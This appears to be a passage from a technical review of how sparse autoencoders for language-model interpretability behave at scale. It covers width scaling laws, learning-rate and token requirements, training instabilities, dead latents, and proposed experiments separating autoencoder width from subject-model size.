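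$$L(n, 32) \approx 1.49\,n^{-0.163} + 0.20$$

| k | Width exponent | Floor | Error at $2^{20}$ latents | Error at $2^{24}$ latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.163 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 128 | 0.221 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

At $k = 32$, going from about one million latents to 16.8 million lowers the error from 0.36 to 0.30. Halving the part of the error above the floor takes about 70 times as many latents at $k = 32$ and about 23 times as many at $k = 128$, so adding latents helps more when more of them can be active. The scaling law holds only while $k$ is far below the number of dimensions. On GPT-2 Small, adding latents made much less difference at $k = 512$.

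The value of 0.30 is a prediction, because the 16-million-latent run ended before it converged.

Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor, since a wide enough autoencoder can reconstruct anything, but the law fitted much better with one. They tentatively suggest that activations contain parts with little structure. To test how such parts would behave, they trained autoencoders on 768-dimensional random noise. The error fell with an exponent of only 0.04, compared with about 0.26 on GPT-2 Small's activations. At these rates, using 16 times as many latents removes about 10% of the error on noise and about 51% on real activations. An error that falls as slowly as it did on noise would look like a floor over any practical range of widths.

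Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *The Geometric Wall*. They propose that activations lie on curved surfaces, which a few straight directions approximate badly. They built 150 artificial surfaces in 128 dimensions and trained TopK autoencoders with 256 to 4,096 latents on them. Among surfaces with at least seven intrinsic dimensions, the number of intrinsic dimensions accounted for 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell with width. Curvature accounted for only 9%, but it better predicted the error that remained at the largest width. When a surface was exactly flat, the autoencoders reconstructed it almost perfectly. Error can therefore fall slowly with width even with at most 4,096 latents and no language model, though these experiments don't show that it would persist at unlimited width.

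The rate of improvement also depends on the layer. Zaher and colleagues fitted a simpler law, without a floor, to 844 of Gemma Scope's autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The width exponent was low in the middle layers and peaked about five sixths of the way through the model, where it came within about 0.03 of the GPT-4 value. Gao and colleagues had measured GPT-4 at the same relative depth, so their law may overestimate how much autoencoders in the middle of a model improve with width.

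But most layers in the suite have only two widths, and the wider autoencoders also trained for longer. Zaher and colleagues therefore describe their results as properties of the published suite rather than as a scaling law for converged autoencoders.

### Learning rates and tokens for wider autoencoders

Gao and colleagues found that the largest learning rate at which training converges falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. Going from 131,072 latents to 16.8 million multiplies $n$ by 128, so the limit drops by a factor of about 11. Someone who tunes the learning rate on a narrow autoencoder and keeps it for a wide one may see training diverge and blame scale, when they could have predicted the problem from a small sweep.

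The best learning rate also depends on when training stops. For a run to convergence, it was about a quarter of the best rate for a run that stops at the compute-optimal point. The best rate varied less across layers and types of activation in GPT-2 Small, by under a factor of two.

Gemma Scope used one learning rate for every width from 16,384 to a million. This fits the square-root rule if the shared rate was below the limit for the widest autoencoders, in which case the narrow ones could have trained faster with a higher one.

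The number of tokens needed for convergence grew as about $n^{0.65}$ on GPT-4 and $n^{0.6}$ on GPT-2 Small, where $n$ is the number of latents. With the GPT-4 exponent, 16 times as many latents need about 6 times as many tokens. Compute is proportional to the number of latents times the number of tokens, so it grows by a factor of about 97. The average latent trains on 62% fewer tokens, because total latent activations grow more slowly than the number of latents. Gao and colleagues point out that this trend must break eventually, since each latent's training signal would otherwise approach zero. The individual fits are noisy, especially for GPT-4, because the team tried only a few learning rates at each width.

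This rule suggests that Gemma Scope's widest autoencoders were undertrained. They have about a million latents, 64 times as many as the narrowest, which have 16,384. The rule implies they would need about 15 times as many tokens, but they were trained on 16 billion, four times as many.

### Larger subject models

Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders on models of different sizes in the GPT-4 family, at $k = 32$. Larger models needed wider autoencoders to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as width increased.

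Koriagin and colleagues got a similar result in a smaller experiment on Qwen3 models. With 32,000 latents and $k = 32$, explained variance was 0.796 on the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.743 on the 8-billion-parameter model.

Part of this effect may come from holding $k$ fixed. Larger models usually have more dimensions, so 32 active latents can span a smaller share of the activation space. If a larger model also represents more features on each token, 32 latents leave more of them out. Neither experiment raised $k$ with subject model size, so they don't show how much of the extra error a larger $k$ would remove.

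### Instabilities in the largest runs

The clearest reports of trouble in large runs are about numerical stability. Gao and colleagues needed gradient clipping, which shrinks the whole gradient whenever its length exceeds a limit, to stop their GPT-4 autoencoders from diverging at higher learning rates. They did not use it on GPT-2 Small. On GPT-4, clipping substantially changed the results of runs that stopped at the compute-optimal point, but not those of runs trained to convergence.

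Small subject models may need gradient clipping too. Anthropic's default recipe of April 2024 includes it, and the results published with that recipe come from models of one and four layers. Anthropic's researchers suspected that the initial weights made clipping necessary, because the reconstruction error at the start of training rose with width.

A short calculation shows why this happens. With zero biases and an encoder that starts as the transpose of the decoder, about half of all ReLU latents fire on any input. If the decoder vectors point in random directions and have length $s$, their contributions add up to roughly

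$$\hat{x} \approx \frac{n\,s^2}{2d}\,x$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. With $s = 0.1$ and $d = 4{,}096$, the first reconstruction is about 1.3 times as long as the input at one million latents and 20 times as long at 16.8 million. The squared error then starts at about 380 times the input's squared length. Shorter starting vectors would prevent this, and so would TopK, which lets only $k$ latents contribute.

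Anthropic hoped that a better initialisation would make gradient clipping unnecessary. In its January 2025 recipe, training starts with about 10,000 active latents per input at any width, which should remove most of the growth, but the recipe still clips gradients. Anthropic doesn't say in the notes whether training would fail without clipping.

Gao and colleagues also adjusted $\varepsilon$, the small constant that Adam adds to a gradient's typical size before dividing by it. They average gradients over the whole batch. In a wider autoencoder each latent fires on a smaller share of the batch, so its averaged gradient is smaller and $\varepsilon$ matters more. If a typical gradient is $10^{-9}$, the common default of $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$ cuts the step to about 9% of its intended size. The value they used in many experiments, $6.25 \times 10^{-10}$, would leave about 62%. They lowered it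 further for some of their largest runs as a precaution, and do not report that any run had failed because $\varepsilon$ was too large.

They also kept a running average of the autoencoder's weights in all their experiments, which let them use slightly higher learning rates.

### Sorting the problems by scale

The table groups problems by how researchers could have found them and lists each one under the first group that fits. The exceptions are problems with a measured trend, which appear under "worse with size".

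| Group | Problem | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Derivable without an experiment | Shrinkage | Calculation with one latent |
| | Rescaling loophole in the L1 penalty | Same reconstruction at a lower penalty |
| | Silent latents that cannot recover | No gradient while a latent is off |
| | Starting error that rises with width | Calculation above, for the 2024 ReLU recipe |
| Seen in small models | Latents that almost never fire | Most latents of the widest one-layer autoencoders in 2023 |
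| | Dense latents | GPT-2 Small: position latents active on 35–40% of tokens |
| | Distortion by large-norm tokens | GPT-2 and small Pythia models |
| | Absorption of general latents by specific ones | A story model, with 300 and 1,000 latents |
| Worse with size | Share of dead latents | Width: 2%, 35% and 65% on Claude 3 Sonnet |
| | Limit on the learning rate | Width: falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$ |
| | Tokens needed to converge | Width: about $n^{0.6}$ to $n^{0.65}$ |
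| | Error at fixed width and k | Subject size: GPT-4 family, Qwen3 |
| Reported only in large runs | Divergence without clipping at higher learning rates | GPT-4 autoencoders |
| | Invalid values in the AuxK loss | OpenAI's runs "at large scale" |
| | Further reduction of Adam's $\varepsilon$ | Some of OpenAI's largest runs, as a precaution |

All three entries in the last group come from one laboratory and concern the arithmetic of training, not what the latents represent. The faults that make latents misleading, such as absorption, appeared in models small enough for an academic group to train. Size made several of these faults worse. In SAEBench, for example, absorption generally increased as dictionaries widened.

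This grouping of problems depends on published results. Anthropic does not report what happened in its 34-million-latent run when gradients grew too large, and few teams outside the large laboratories have trained autoencoders with more than a million latents. A single careful run on a small model could move a problem out of the last group.

### Remedies that did not carry over

Small models were a less reliable guide to remedies than to problems. Ghost gradients, for example, helped Anthropic's one-layer models far more than its larger ones. By March 2024, according to Anthropic's notes, its researchers had fixed bugs and made other changes to training, and several earlier interventions no longer gave meaningful improvements. In the February notes, they wrote that they had changed their minds about ghost gradients, a setting of the Adam optimiser and a pruning step. A remedy can stop helping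 because the subject model is larger, or because another change has already solved the problem it addressed. Anthropic did not publish an experiment to separate these explanations.

The recipe that replaced ghost gradients kept dead latents under 1% on transformers of several sizes, at widths up to single-digit millions, but a similar recipe left 35% dead at about four million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. Width alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since the widths are of the same order. The larger subject model, the training length, or the learning rate, which Templeton and colleagues chose by extrapolation, may explain it.

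### Whether wide autoencoders on small models would have shown the same

Most of these problems may depend on the autoencoder's width, and researchers may have met them late only because they rarely trained wide autoencoders on small models. There is good evidence for this. Most latents went almost or entirely unused in the widest one-layer autoencoders of 2023, and also in autoencoders with two million latents trained on GPT-2 Small without countermeasures. The number of tokens needed to converge also grew with nearly the same exponent on GPT-2 Small as on GPT-4.

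The strongest evidence against width being the only cause is the difference between Anthropic's smaller transformers and Claude 3 Sonnet at a few million latents. Results from the GPT-4 family also show directly that the subject model's size affects reconstruction, at least with a fixed $k$. On present evidence, width seems to explain most of the optimisation problems, while the error at a given width also depends on the subject model. The cause of the dead latents on Claude 3 Sonnet is still unknown.

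A useful first test would repeat OpenAI's largest run with GPT-2 Small as the subject model, keeping the 16.8 million latents, 40 billion tokens and the same recipe. The autoencoder would have about 26 billion parameters, and its encoder would need less than a fifth of the compute per token needed for a model with 4,096 dimensions. Researchers would sweep the learning rate with and without clipping, log every invalid value in the auxiliary loss and count dead latents throughout. If training diverged without clipping at the learning rates that worked best with clipping, the problem would not require a large subject model. If training ran smoothly, the subject model would become the most likely cause.

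To measure how much each kind of scale contributes, researchers would need to vary all three independently. Koriagin and colleagues do part of this with a grid that crosses width with the numbers of total and distinct training tokens, but the grid stops at 128,000 latents and has one run per setting. They change the subject model only at a single width, where they also replace BatchTopK with TopK.

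A fuller experiment could take three models from one family, trained on the same text, and train autoencoders with about 130,000, one million and eight million latents on each, for several training lengths. A million latents is 1,365 per dimension in GPT-2 Small but 256 per dimension in a model with 4,096 dimensions, so the experiment should compare models both at equal autoencoder width and at equal width per dimension. Each model should also have one set of runs with $k$ fixed and another with $k$ proportional to its number of dimensions.

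Each dictionary width needs its own training run. For example, the first 16,000 latents of a wide autoencoder are a poor substitute for an autoencoder trained with 16,000. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reordered the latents of trained TopK autoencoders and fitted a law for the error when only the first $G$ remain. At $k = 32$, the fitted coefficients imply that doubling the full width with $G$ fixed raises the width-dependent part of the error by about 20%.

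If dead latents and divergence appeared at the same width in all three subject models, laboratories could test future recipes on small models, using less compute. If these problems appeared at the same number of latents per dimension, small models would show them at smaller widths than large models. But if the problems got worse with subject size at every matched width and training length, laboratories would have to keep testing recipes on the models they want to study.
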